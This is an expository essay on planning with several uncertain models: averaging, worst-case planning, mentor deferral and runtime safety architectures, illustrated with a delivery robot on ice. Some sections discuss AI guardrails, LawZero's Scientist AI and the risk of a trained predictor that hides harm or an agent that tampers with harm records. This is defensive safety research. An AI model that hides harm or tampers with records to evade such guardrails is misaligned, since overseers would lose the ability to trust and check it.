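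The best policy therefore usually needs a memory, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about which model is correct. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate this with a game in which an agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its category until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. An agent trained with a standard learning algorithm would repeat a wrong guess about a new picture indefinitely. Another agent, which ruled out each wrong guess and tried the next most likely category, did better on new pictures, although the two did equally well on the training pictures.

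They also prove that the best policy may include actions that are wrong under each model taken alone. Suppose the delivery robot can stop before the suspected ice patch and test the grip, at a cost of 1 unit, and that the test always reveals whether B is right. The test is a waste if A is true, because the robot should drive on, and also if B is true, because it should take the detour straight away. But at B's weight of 4.7 per cent, testing and then choosing a route costs about 1.1 units on average, against 2 for the detour and 4.7 for the fast route. A robot that plans with either model alone would never run the test, because the test's value comes entirely from not knowing which model is right.

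Averaging the plans of separate models does not replace this. Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies, each on a different resample of 200 levels of a video game. On new levels, a simple mixture of the four did better than a single policy from a standard algorithm, but worse than four policies that the researchers trained together with a penalty for disagreeing with the combined policy.

Learning during use is attractive when mistakes do little harm. Ni and colleagues give the example of a choice between two slot machines over 100 plays, where the agent's data cover only the first machine. An agent that averages tries the unknown machine a few times, stays with it if it pays better, and loses very little if it pays worse. The delivery robot can't experiment like this, because models A and B disagree only about crashes, and it would have to risk a crash to learn which model is right.

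The models would be easier to tell apart if their predictions also differed about something harmless. If B predicted a small skid on 1 trip in 20 as well as the occasional crash, about 60 trips without a skid would be as informative as 3,000 trips without a crash. This is a good reason to include minor symptoms of a hazard in a model, even if the symptoms are harmless.

### Averaging costs and averaging paths

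The robot should also score how bad each model's rollout is and average those scores, rather than average the predicted positions. Suppose it brakes at a junction. A dry-road model predicts that it will stop 1 metre short of the kerb, and an ice model predicts that it will slide 3 metres past the kerb into traffic. With weights of 95 and 5 per cent, the average stopping point is 0.8 metres short of the kerb, a safe position that neither model predicts. Averaging the scores instead takes the accident into account, weighted by its 5 per cent probability.

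Some planners pass only the average prediction from one step to the next because this is simple and fast. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) tested this method against several alternatives in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. They warn that small biases can compound quickly and that the method gives no measure of how good the predicted state is.

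An average of several epidemic forecasts can understate the peak. The simplest method, which *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) uses as a benchmark, takes the mean of the models' predictions for each date. If one model predicts a peak of 1,000 patients in March and another predicts the same peak in May, the average has two peaks of about 500. A hospital that prepares 500 beds will run out if either model is right. A 2020 paper states the general point in its title, *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*.

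Tomo, Tamano and Yoneoka (2026) illustrate this in *Estimating Consensus Epidemic Trajectories via a Constrained Power Fréchet Mean* with five curves from a standard epidemic model, each with different parameter values based on early COVID-19 data. Taking the average or the median at each date produced curves with flattened or multiple peaks, and neither curve satisfied the equations of the model that produced the originals. Their method shifts the curves in time so that the peaks line up, and requires the combined curve to obey the equations for the infectious group. This gives a single realistic curve, but a planner who cares about extremes would still need the originals.

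Forecasters face a similar choice when they combine probability distributions. The tutorial *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* compares two methods. The linear pool averages the models' probabilities, as Bayesian averaging does, so its variance includes the spread between models. The other method averages the models' quantiles, such as their medians and 90th percentiles, which cancels the spread between models as if it were sampling error.

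An earlier version of the tutorial uses two bell curves as an example, one with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 and the other with mean 120 and standard deviation 5. With equal weights, both methods give a combined mean of 110. But the linear pool gives a 1.2 per cent chance of a value above 130, and the quantile average gives 0.4 per cent. If 130 is the hospital's capacity, the estimated risk of exceeding it is three times as high with the linear pool.

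### One model per rollout

A planner that samples from a set of models can draw a new model at every step of a rollout or keep one throughout. Chua and colleagues tried both with a set of five neural networks and 20 rollouts for each candidate plan. This choice can hide a hazard.

Suppose one network in five predicts that the surface is slick and that the robot will drift 10 cm sideways at every step, while the other four predict no drift. The kerb is 1 metre away and the rollout lasts 20 steps. If the planner draws one network for each rollout and keeps it throughout, one rollout in five drifts 2 metres and goes over the kerb. If it redraws at every step from the same networks with the same weights, a typical rollout drifts about 40 cm, and only about 1 in 400 reaches the kerb.

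Redrawing the network at every step treats the road as if it might change at every step. This does little harm when the accident takes only one step, such as hitting a pothole, because the planner still draws the network that predicts it one time in five. The harm comes with lasting dangers, such as ice or a worn brake. Redrawing also removes any reason to test the grip, because what the robot learns at one step of the rollout doesn't apply to the next.

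Chua and colleagues note that keeping one network per rollout matches the assumption that the true dynamics do not change over time. It also lets the planner separate chance from lack of knowledge by comparing the variance within each network's rollouts with the variance between the networks' averages. In their four simulated control tasks, however, the method of passing uncertainty along a rollout made only a minor difference, less than the type of network did. None of those tasks centred on a rare, lasting hazard, so this result is weak evidence that redrawing the network during a rollout is safe. Ni and colleagues keep one network per rollout, from a set of 100, because the expected-return objective requires it.

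Even then, the robot may never draw the model that matters. If B has 4.7 per cent of the weight and the robot draws a model for each of 20 rollouts, there is a 38 per cent chance that no rollout uses B. The robot can avoid this by running some rollouts in every model and weighting the results afterwards.

### Forecasting and AI risk

Public health forecasters routinely combine models, and the tutorial calls ensembles the "gold standard" for real-time forecasting in the field. Their methods are often simpler than Bayesian averaging. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) reports that, from November 2021, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub used the equally weighted median of the teams' forecasts. A second version gave more weight to teams with better past scores. The equally weighted median performed more consistently over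 time than other models in the hub, though it was not always the most accurate for a given date.

*Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* reports a similar result for England during the Omicron waves from November 2021 to December 2022. The combined projections were in general the most accurate. They matched the data better while the epidemic was growing or shrinking steadily than near its peaks and troughs, which is a limitation because hospitals most need a warning just before a peak.

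The median is a poor choice for rare hazards. If five models predict no surge and a sixth predicts a severe one, the median is still no surge. This protects the forecast against one bad model, but it would also remove B's prediction from any set in which most models resemble A. Forecasters can keep more information by collecting whole simulated curves. *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* describes a round of the European COVID-19 Scenario Hub in which most models supplied 100 curves each, covering up to a year. Users can then work out the harm each curve would bring before averaging.

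Some researchers now want to treat the risks of AI in the same way. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the chance of harms such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. Many participants expected the field to need several risk models, partly because different questions call for different models. A regulator checking whether a system has crossed a danger threshold needs a different model from an engineer comparing safeguards.

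The other reason is uncertainty about which model structure is right. Jackson and colleagues propose keeping several models with different assumptions and averaging their results, and they cite Bayesian model averaging in climate science, epidemiology and weather forecasting as precedents. They add that models can be useful together even when their estimates differ widely. Two models might give different values for the expected annual damage and still rank the same safeguard first.

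The comparison with weather forecasting is limited because a forecaster can check every model against the next day's weather, and the weights soon reflect a long record of successes and failures. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the catastrophes they consider have not occurred, so nobody can validate the models against them. The weights would therefore depend heavily on expert judgement, or on how well the models predict smaller incidents. Jackson and colleagues suggest that conservative, upper-bound estimates may be more suitable for enforcing danger thresholds.

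## The case for acting on the worst plausible model

An agent can get a conservative estimate from several models by finding the one that predicts the most harm and planning as if it were true. In worst-case planning, the agent works out what each candidate plan would earn under every model in the set, notes the lowest figure for each plan, and picks the plan whose lowest figure is highest:

max over π of min over m of J(π, m).

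This objective replaces the average over models with a minimum. For the delivery robot, the fast route loses nothing under model A and an average of 100 units a trip under model B, so its worst case is a loss of 100. The detour loses 2 under either model, so the robot takes the detour. The calculation does not use the probability of B.

Acting on the worst plausible model is attractive when the hazard has never occurred, because nobody has to defend a precise probability for it. But anyone can write down a model in which a robot's detour leads off a cliff, and a robot that took every such model seriously would never move. The designer therefore has to limit the set to plausible models, and the robot's behavior depends heavily on which models count as plausible.

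### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use posterior weight to decide which models count as plausible. Their agent is an idealised reinforcement learner, a program that learns to act from rewards. It can have infinitely many models, as long as they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every model starts with some weight above zero. A model can use the whole history of actions and observations to predict what comes next, so the agent need not assume that the same situations recur or that it can recover from a mistake. At each step, the agent does the following.

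1. It updates the posterior weight of every model.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps them from the top down until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β, such as 0.95.
3. For each policy, it finds the lowest value under any of the kept models. The value is the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
4. It selects the policy with the highest of these lowest values. Cohen and Hutter call that figure the pessimistic value.
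5. It decides whether to follow this policy or let a mentor choose the next action.

The fraction β sets how pessimistic the agent is. If β is close to 0, the agent keeps only the most probable model. As β approaches 1, the agent has to guard against increasingly unlikely models.

Earlier work on robust planning assumes that the agent knows the approximate transition probabilities in every state. Cohen and Hutter point out that to learn them, the agent would have to observe every failure that the robust plan is supposed to avoid. Their agent needs only a set of models and a prior.

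### Why the agent needs a mentor

Pessimism can stop an agent from learning. Once the robot takes the detour, A and B predict the same result for every trip, so their weights no longer change. A robot that started at even odds and planned for the worst case would take the detour forever and could never build up a record of 3,000 fast trips by itself.

The mentor, which can be a human or an existing policy that the designers trust, solves this problem. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their posterior weights, and calculates the reward the mentor would get if both were right. If that reward exceeds the agent's own pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also takes over if the pessimistic value is zero, which means that for every policy, at least one kept model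 predicts zero reward.

The robot's mentor could be a human operator with a remote control. When the robot draws model A and a model of an operator who likes the fast route, deferring looks 2 units better than the detour, so it sometimes hands over control. If the operator then takes the fast route, the robot gains evidence about the ice.

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls to zero. They give no figure for how long this takes. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails with equal probability at every step, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives one half. For any value of β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

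### Events without precedent

The main safety theorem is about events that have never happened. For any such event within certain limits of complexity, if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it, though the mentor still might. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof uses a hypothetical model that matches the true model until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Before the event, both models give the same probability to everything the agent observes, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the hypothetical model in its set. Any policy that would trigger the event then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses a policy with a higher worst-case value if there is one, and otherwise defers to the mentor.

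The probability that the agent ever breaks the precedent is at most

(1 − β) / w,

where w is the twin's prior weight. If w is 1 in 1,000 and the designer wants this probability to be at most 5 per cent, β must be at least 0.99995. At β = 0.95 the formula gives 50, which is no guarantee at all, since a probability can't exceed 1. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control can help by moving weight to the true model before the agent takes over. The twin's weight rises only in proportion, however. If it starts with a thousandth of the true model's weight, it can never hold more than about a thousandth of the total.

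The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The true environment is one of the agent's models.
- The set also contains the twin. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a computer could run within chosen limits on time and memory, and by considering only events that a program could recognise within related limits.
- Every reward the agent really receives is above some positive minimum, so zero is worse than anything it has experienced.

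To conclude that a catastrophe will probably never happen, one must also trust the mentor not to cause it.

The robot's hand-built set, by contrast, has no twin for fallen power lines or for anything else that nobody thought of, so the theorem gives no protection against them at any β. The protection comes from the enormous class of models, whose size also makes the agent impossible to run as specified. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is tractable only when the class is very simple.

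In the theorem, an event is a fact about the history up to and including the latest action. "The robot drives onto the fast route" is such an event, but whether it then skids is not, because that depends on chance. After 3,000 fast trips, driving onto the fast route has precedent, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. But if all those trips were in summer, "the robot takes the fast route in freezing weather" has never happened. A sufficiently pessimistic robot would probably leave the first such trip to its mentor, which is what we would want from a new driver. It would be equally reluctant to try harmless new things, since these have twins too.

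### A committee of theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the same idea to the narrower question of whether a guardrail (a type of safety filter) should block an action proposed by an AI system. The guardrail decides using an upper bound on the probability that the action will cause harm, which it derives from a set of theories (world models that also predict harm).

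They illustrate this with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions works if most members agree with the correct one, but it can fail if that member is in the minority. Suppose nine out of ten members see no risk in an action and the tenth puts the chance of harm at 50 per cent. The average is 5 per cent, so the action would pass a limit of 10 per cent. If the tenth member is right, the true risk is ten times the average. The highest estimate, 50 per cent, is a valid upper bound on the risk whichever member is right.

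Real theories are not equally plausible, so the guardrail needs a rule for which ones to include. Rank them by posterior weight, and write p₁ for the highest weight, p₂ for the next and so on. The guardrail keeps the n-th theory if

pₙ ≥ α (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ).

The guardrail keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The top theory always passes. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories predicts.

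Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds this bound, for any action at any time, provided that

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory).

The proof depends on a property of Bayesian updating that Cohen and Hutter also use. If the true theory generates the data, the chance that its weight ever falls below a fraction δ of its prior weight is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of the weight to the price of a stock that offers no expected profit. If the price had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever rising twentyfold, an investor could make money on average by buying the stock and selling it if it reached that price.

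They also give a simpler rule for cases where the observations are independent draws from the same distribution. The guardrail finds the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm, and uses that theory's probability of harm as the bound. For the robot this is always B, however small its weight, because A gives a crash a probability of zero. The result depends on that probability being exactly zero. If A put the chance of a crash at 1 in 10 million, the rule would switch from B to A after about 9,200 quiet trips. The guarantee also begins only after some unspecified amount of data, and it doesn't cover a robot that collects its data in summer and then drives in winter.

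### Why the true theory needs some prior weight

A theory with a prior weight of zero keeps a posterior weight of zero whatever the data. The robot's set contains no theory that includes fallen power lines, which amounts to giving every such theory a prior of zero. No theory in the set can then account for the danger they pose, and the bound may be far below the real danger. The condition on α also fails, since α would have to be less than zero.

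The guarantee can still hold when the true theory has a very small prior weight, but only if α is very small too. If that weight is 1 in a million and δ is 5 per cent, α must be below 0.00000005. The guardrail may then have to keep a great many theories, including false ones that predict harm from almost everything. This problem is worst when the true theory is detailed and the prior favours simple ones.

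If no theory is exactly true, the weight can still concentrate on the theories closest to the truth, as it does in averaging, but these may be badly wrong about a rare accident.

The theories can also differ over what counts as harm. Under one theory, the harm variable is 1 when harm has occurred, and under another it is 1 when the system has recorded harm. The two make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so they fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, the guardrail will probably keep both. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering, before there is any example to learn from. This is a good argument for keeping theories that have fit the data equally well so far.

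### The two rules applied to the robot

After 3,000 quiet trips, A has 95.3 per cent of the weight and B, the ice model, has 4.7 per cent. At β = 0.95, A's weight exceeds the threshold, so the robot drops B and takes the fast route, but at β = 0.96 A's weight is below the threshold, so the robot keeps B and takes the detour. Under the second rule, A and B together have 100 per cent of the weight, so the robot keeps B if α is at most about 0.047. With two models, the rules are equivalent if α = 1 − β.

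At these weights, a robot that is "95 per cent pessimistic" is therefore less cautious than one that averages, which takes the detour. The table shows how many quiet trips someone else would have to make on the fast route before each robot, starting from even odds, chose that route itself.

| Method | Crash costs 100,000 units | Crash costs 1,000,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 3,900 | 6,200 |
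| Worst case, β = 0.95 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Worst case, β = 0.99 | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| Worst case, β = 0.999 | 6,900 | 6,900 |

Averaging multiplies each model's weight by the loss it predicts, so a larger loss from a crash keeps the robot on the detour for longer. The β and α rules select models by weight alone, so once B is out of the set, the robot ignores the crash however large the loss would be. To make worst-case planning at least as cautious as averaging, the designer has to take the losses into account when choosing β. For this robot, β must be at least 0.98, or 0.998 if the loss from a crash is ten times as large.

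The robot example also lets us check the harm bound. B's prior weight is one half, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires α to be just under 0.025. The guardrail then drops B after about 3,660 fast trips without a crash. In a town where B is true, a robot has a 2.6 per cent chance of completing that many, so the guardrail would wrongly drop B at that rate, which is within the 5 per cent the guarantee allows.

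With more models, the two rules can give very different results. Suppose A has 60 per cent of the weight and 40 hazard models have 1 per cent each. At β = 0.95, the first rule keeps A and 36 of the hazard models, dropping the other four by an arbitrary tie-break. At α = 0.05, the second rule drops all 40, because even the first has only 1/61 of the total weight up to and including it. At α = 0.01, it keeps them all. If the designer had combined the 40 into a single model with 40 per cent of the weight, both rules would have kept it at any of these settings. A hazard can therefore drop out of the set just because someone described it in more detail.

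### One policy for a whole set of models

Some researchers avoid this problem by not weighting the models. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) considers experts who disagree about how to model the conservation of an endangered bird. If there is no reason to trust one expert more than another, the planner can look for a single policy with the best worst-case reward over all their models. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) studies much the same problem under a different name. In both papers, the set of models is finite and the agent isn't told which one is true, as in Ghosh and colleagues' epistemic POMDP, but there is no probability distribution over the models.

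Galesloot and colleagues give the example of an agent that must cross a small grid to an exit without hitting an obstacle. The obstacle can be in any of three places, each represented by a different model. The agent cannot see its own position, only whether the obstacle is in its current row, and the wind sometimes blows it south. The best policy for any one model hits the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the others. Under the robust policy, the agent first moves up at least twice to counter the wind, and uses a small memory to work out which model it is in. Its chance of hitting the obstacle is at most about 2 per cent in all three models.

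Their algorithm alternates between finding the model in which the current policy does worst and adjusting the policy to do better in that model. It uses what the models have in common to find the worst one without testing each separately, and it handled a set of about 131,000 models. On that set, the best policy from standard methods that averaged over ten randomly chosen models achieved 64 per cent of the full algorithm's worst-case score. The new algorithm achieved 91 per cent when trained on only the same ten models. On a set of 1,600 models, however, one of the averaging methods beat the full algorithm by 10 per cent. The algorithm had an hour to run and does not guarantee the best policy.

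Bovy and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which an opponent picks the model and the agent picks the policy. They show that the best worst-case value equals the value an averaging agent would get under the least favourable weights. For the robot, any weights that give B at least 2 per cent are least favourable.

The best policy in this game may be random. Suppose one of two alleys is blocked, the robot does not know which, and it loses 10 units if it enters the blocked one. Always choosing the same alley loses 10 units in one of the models, but tossing a coin loses an average of 5 in both. This lowers the worst average loss, but the robot can still lose 10 units.

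Bovy and colleagues tested their method on a standard problem in which an agent searches a grid for good rocks. The robust policies earned close to what policies designed for the right model earned, and much more than policies designed for the wrong one. But planning took 2 to 5 times as long as solving each model separately when there were two models, and 65 times as long when there were four.

They also warn that all the experts must use the same scale for rewards, because otherwise the policy will favour the expert with the most extreme numbers. A related problem arises if one model predicts a terrible outcome whatever the agent does. Suppose that in a fourth model the robot loses 200 units on either route. The worst case is then a loss of 200 for both, so worst-case planning no longer gives a reason to prefer the detour. Cohen and Hutter's agent would call its mentor if every policy had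 a worst-case value of zero. Another option is to minimise regret, the difference between what a policy earns in a model and the most that any policy could earn there. The fourth model adds no regret to either route, so the robot would still choose the detour.

### Fixed models and changing models

The worst case also depends on when the opponent has to commit to a model. In the problems that Bovy, Galesloot and their colleagues study, the opponent picks one model at the start and cannot change it. Many older methods for robust planning let it pick again at every step, because planning is easier if the uncertainty at each step is independent of the rest. Galesloot and colleagues point out that this independence assumption can be overly conservative.

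Suppose a robot's route follows two streets, exactly one of which is icy. Driving over the ice means a loss of 10 units, and a detour around both streets means a loss of 15. If the ice stays where it is, the robot will cross it once, so the worst loss on the direct route is 10 and the robot should go direct. If the opponent can move the ice, the robot could meet it on both streets. The worst loss is then 20, so the robot takes the detour, even though only one street is actually icy.

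An opponent that can change models can also keep the same one, so it can do at least as much damage as one that must commit. A fixed model also lets the agent learn. For example, once the robot has driven over ice on the first street, it can conclude that the second is clear.

If the model can change at every step, an averaging planner may underestimate a lasting hazard, as in the sideways drift example. A worst-case planner overestimates it, because the opponent picks the dangerous model every time. If the hazard does change, as when ice melts, the designer can include a model of how it changes.

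### LawZero's Scientist AI

The most ambitious current project in this area is Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director. LawZero announced a formal safety case for it on 2 July 2026 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, current version 14 July) gives the full argument.

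The core of the design is a Predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers on the world. Separate code takes any actions the system needs, and a guardrail withholds outputs when the Predictor's estimate of their risk is too high.

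The Predictor's training target is a single posterior probability, averaged over all theories. A theory here is a causal model, a program that specifies how each variable depends on others. Every theory has a positive prior probability, which the data then update. The network can estimate the target directly, or by sampling possible explanations and averaging over those.

The guardrail uses the same averaged estimate. It withholds an output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold, compared with withholding it. (The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)).) The safety case also calls this threshold α, but it is unrelated to the α that decides which theories to keep. The 2024 rule instead looks for the most alarming plausible theory. Scientist AI, as the safety case describes it, is therefore closer to averaging than to worst-case planning. For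 the committee of ten, its estimate would be 5 per cent, not 50.

Log-odds make the guardrail more sensitive to small risks. After 3,000 quiet trips, the averaged probability of a crash on the next fast trip is about 47 in a million. If the probability on the detour were 1 in a million, the fast route would raise the log-odds by 3.85, as much as going from 1 per cent to 32 per cent. A guardrail that compared plain differences in probability would barely respond to the increase from 1 to 47 in a million.

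Checking one output at a time can still miss a risk that builds up. The chance of a crash on the next fast trip is tiny, but the chance of at least one crash in the next 3,000 is about 4.5 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore separately assume that the total risk from all the outputs stays within an acceptable limit.

The central theorem of the safety case concerns a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor that systematically hides harm. The theorem bounds the probability of this outcome by the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and the other is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Neither number can be computed directly in practice, but Bengio and colleagues argue that the product is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors,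 which nothing in the training rewards.

The theorem measures safety against the posterior, so it does not help if the posterior is wrong. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. They also exclude harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data. A perfectly honest Predictor with the robot's record would still assign the ice model a probability of 4.7 per cent, and a lower one after every further quiet trip.

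In principle, a designer could combine the two approaches by having Scientist AI's guardrail use the most alarming theory that passes the 2024 rule, but this would be hard to compute. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2024 that finding the set of theories to keep is much harder than approximating the posterior, and the guardrail would have to search that set every time it checked an action.

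## The case for dividing planning between simple and detailed models

A robot that searched a large set of models before every action would rarely move. Even a single detailed simulator is often too slow for planning, so engineers usually use a simple model for work that has to be fast and a detailed one for work that has to be accurate.

On this view, the engineer doesn't have to divide posterior weight among the models. She accepts that the delivery robot's model A, which assumes constant grip, is cruder than the physics simulator C, and uses A anyway because it is quick. *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) describes a large family of methods that use simple models for speed and return to a detailed one to guarantee the accuracy of the final result. The guarantee is relative to the detailed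 model, so if C leaves out fallen power lines, combining it with A will not correct the omission.

### Detailed at first, simple further ahead

A planner that replans constantly carries out only the first part of each plan, so the rest can be less detailed. Control engineers call this kind of planning model predictive control. *Model Predictive Control with Models of Different Granularity* (Brüdigam, Prader and colleagues, 2021) uses a detailed model for the near future and a simplified one with longer time steps after that. The scheme is recursively feasible, which means that if the planner can find a plan that meets all the constraints now, it will also find one at the next step. *Model Hierarchy Predictive Control of Robotic Systems* (2020) constrains the simple part of the plan to start from a state consistent with the end of the detailed part.

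*Multi-Timescale Model Predictive Control for Slow-Fast Systems* (Schroth, Morton and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why dividing planning between simple and detailed models can work. Under certain conditions, the influence of a modelling error shrinks exponentially the further ahead it lies. If it shrank by 20 per cent per step, an error 20 steps ahead would have about 1 per cent of the influence of an immediate one. The paper's planner switches to a model of only the slow movements and makes each time step longer than the last. On three simulated robot problems, it ran up to about ten times as fast.

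A planner can use an accurate model for a robot's next movement and a relaxed model, which leaves out some of the detail, for what comes after. The next movement then obeys the accurate model, but nothing guarantees that it leads to a good state. *Online Multi-Contact Receding Horizon Planning via Value Function Approximation* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this on plans for a humanoid robot walking over slopes. The approach made planning fast enough to run during the walk, but the robot could reach states from which the planner failed to find a way to continue. Including rotation in the relaxed model turned out to be critical.

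The delivery robot could use C for the next 2 metres and A for the rest of the street. If there is ice 5 metres ahead on level ground, C will predict it in time for the robot to stop. If the ice is at the bottom of a ramp too steep to brake on or climb back up, the robot will already be on the ramp when C predicts it. The arrangement is safe only if the detailed part of the plan is long enough for the robot to back out of anything the simple part missed.

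The simple model still needs to include any danger that should affect the choice of route. *Multi-Phase Optimal Control Problems for Efficient Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with acados* (2024) suggests that a planner could apply computationally demanding constraints only in the first part of the plan, because in practice constraints tend to matter there. That is reasonable for most constraints, but if the robot checks for ice only over the next 2 metres, it will choose a street without considering ice.

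### A margin for the simple model's errors

FaSTrack, short for "fast and safe tracking", lets a robot plan entirely with a simple model and adds a safety margin that engineers calculate from a detailed model. Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *FaSTrack*, and Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) generalised it in a longer paper with the same short title.

The margin comes from an imaginary chase. The simple model's position runs away, the detailed model's position pursues it, and wind or other disturbances help the runaway. Write r for the state of the pursuer relative to the runaway and ℓ(r) for the gap between them. The value of the chase is

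V(r) = sup inf max ℓ(r(t)),

where the maximum is over time, the infimum is over everything the pursuer can do, and the supremum is over everything the runaway and the disturbances can do. The lowest value of V gives the tracking error bound, a gap that the pursuer never has to exceed however badly the others behave.

Engineers do this calculation once, before the robot sets out, and it does not depend on where the obstacles are.

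1. It enlarges every obstacle it detects by the tracking error bound.
2. It plans a path around the enlarged obstacles with the simple model.
3. It follows the path with any controller it likes, unless the gap approaches the bound. Then it switches to the controller that the chase calculation found to be optimal.

In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, the detailed model of a car had five variables and the simple one had three. The bound on the gap between the two models was 0.065 units and took about 23 hours to compute on a desktop machine. Each replanning then took about 66 milliseconds. The actual gap stayed below 0.05 units because the simulated disturbances were random rather than chosen to widen it. In another simulation, a drone with a ten-variable model stayed within its bound of 0.9 units even in the worst wind the model allowed.

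The guarantee assumes that the detailed model is right and that disturbances stay within set limits. It also assumes that the sensors detect obstacles from at least the bound plus one planning step away, and that the obstacles don't move. In the car example, the limit on sideways disturbance was a fifth of the planned speed. If the car slid sideways on ice faster than that, the guarantee would no longer hold.

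The designer can allow for ice by raising the limit, but this widens the margin. A robot 0.6 metres wide with a margin of 0.2 metres on each side needs a gap of 1 metre. If allowing for ice raises the margin to 0.8 metres, the robot needs a gap of 2.2 metres, which would keep it off many pavements. If the disturbance is strong enough, the pursuer can't keep up and the bound grows with time.

A robot can avoid using the widest margin everywhere. *Planning, Fast and Slow* (2017) extends FaSTrack to several planning models, so that a robot can plan quickly with a large margin in open space and slowly with a small margin in tight spots. Chen and colleagues also mention that a robot could have several safety controllers and choose between them based on the size of the disturbances it observes. The delivery robot could have one margin for dry roads and another for freezing weather, and use a thermometer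 to choose between them.

FaSTrack is also a form of worst-case planning, but it considers only the worst disturbances within one model. This takes much less computation than searching a set of models while driving, but it protects only against what someone put into the detailed model beforehand.

### The Simplex architecture

FaSTrack plans with the simple model and uses the detailed one to set the limits. The Simplex architecture reverses these roles, combining a complex controller that performs well but that nobody has fully verified with a simple backup that engineers have proved safe. A verified decision module switches to the backup when the complex controller's next action could be dangerous and switches back once the system is safe. *S3A* (2012) sums up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and mentions uses in avionics, pacemakers and remote-controlled cars. The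 backup can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which uses a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre to stop aircraft from flying into the ground.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint, and recoverable if the backup can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. A car speeding towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one. The system therefore has to switch to the backup while its state is still recoverable. A common method is to shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the system could move in one time step, and to switch as soon as the system leaves the smaller region.

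Suppose the delivery robot is heading for a kerb at 2 metres per second and its backup is to brake. With a grip coefficient of 0.6, typical of a dry road, it stops in 0.34 metres. If the module checks ten times a second, the robot travels 0.2 metres between checks, so the module should brake once the kerb is less than 0.54 metres away. With a coefficient of 0.1, typical of ice, the robot needs 2.04 metres to stop and slides at least 1.5 metres into the road. The brakes, the backup and the switch all work as designed, but the recoverable region is wrong because it came from model A.

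Simplex is attractive because its guarantee does not depend on the complex controller, which can be a neural network that nobody understands. It still depends on the recoverable region, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the way engineers characterise this region continues to limit how well the switch can work. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the backup and the decision module must also run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating system crash that stops either of them ends the guarantee. For this reason, one version of Simplex puts both on a separate processor.

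In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof with checks while the system is running, so that the backup can be a neural network too. They prove that the architecture is safe and demonstrate it on simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, which avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. But like the advance proof, these checks need a model of what the commands will do.

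A simple model can be pessimistic. The designer could assume a grip of 0.1 everywhere, which is no harder to compute than 0.6, and have the robot brake 2.24 metres from any kerb it approaches at that speed. This would make the robot slower on dry days. Where that is acceptable, it seems the best use of a simple model for a known hazard, because a pessimistic constant is easy to verify and does not rely on the detailed simulator.

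### One estimate from two models

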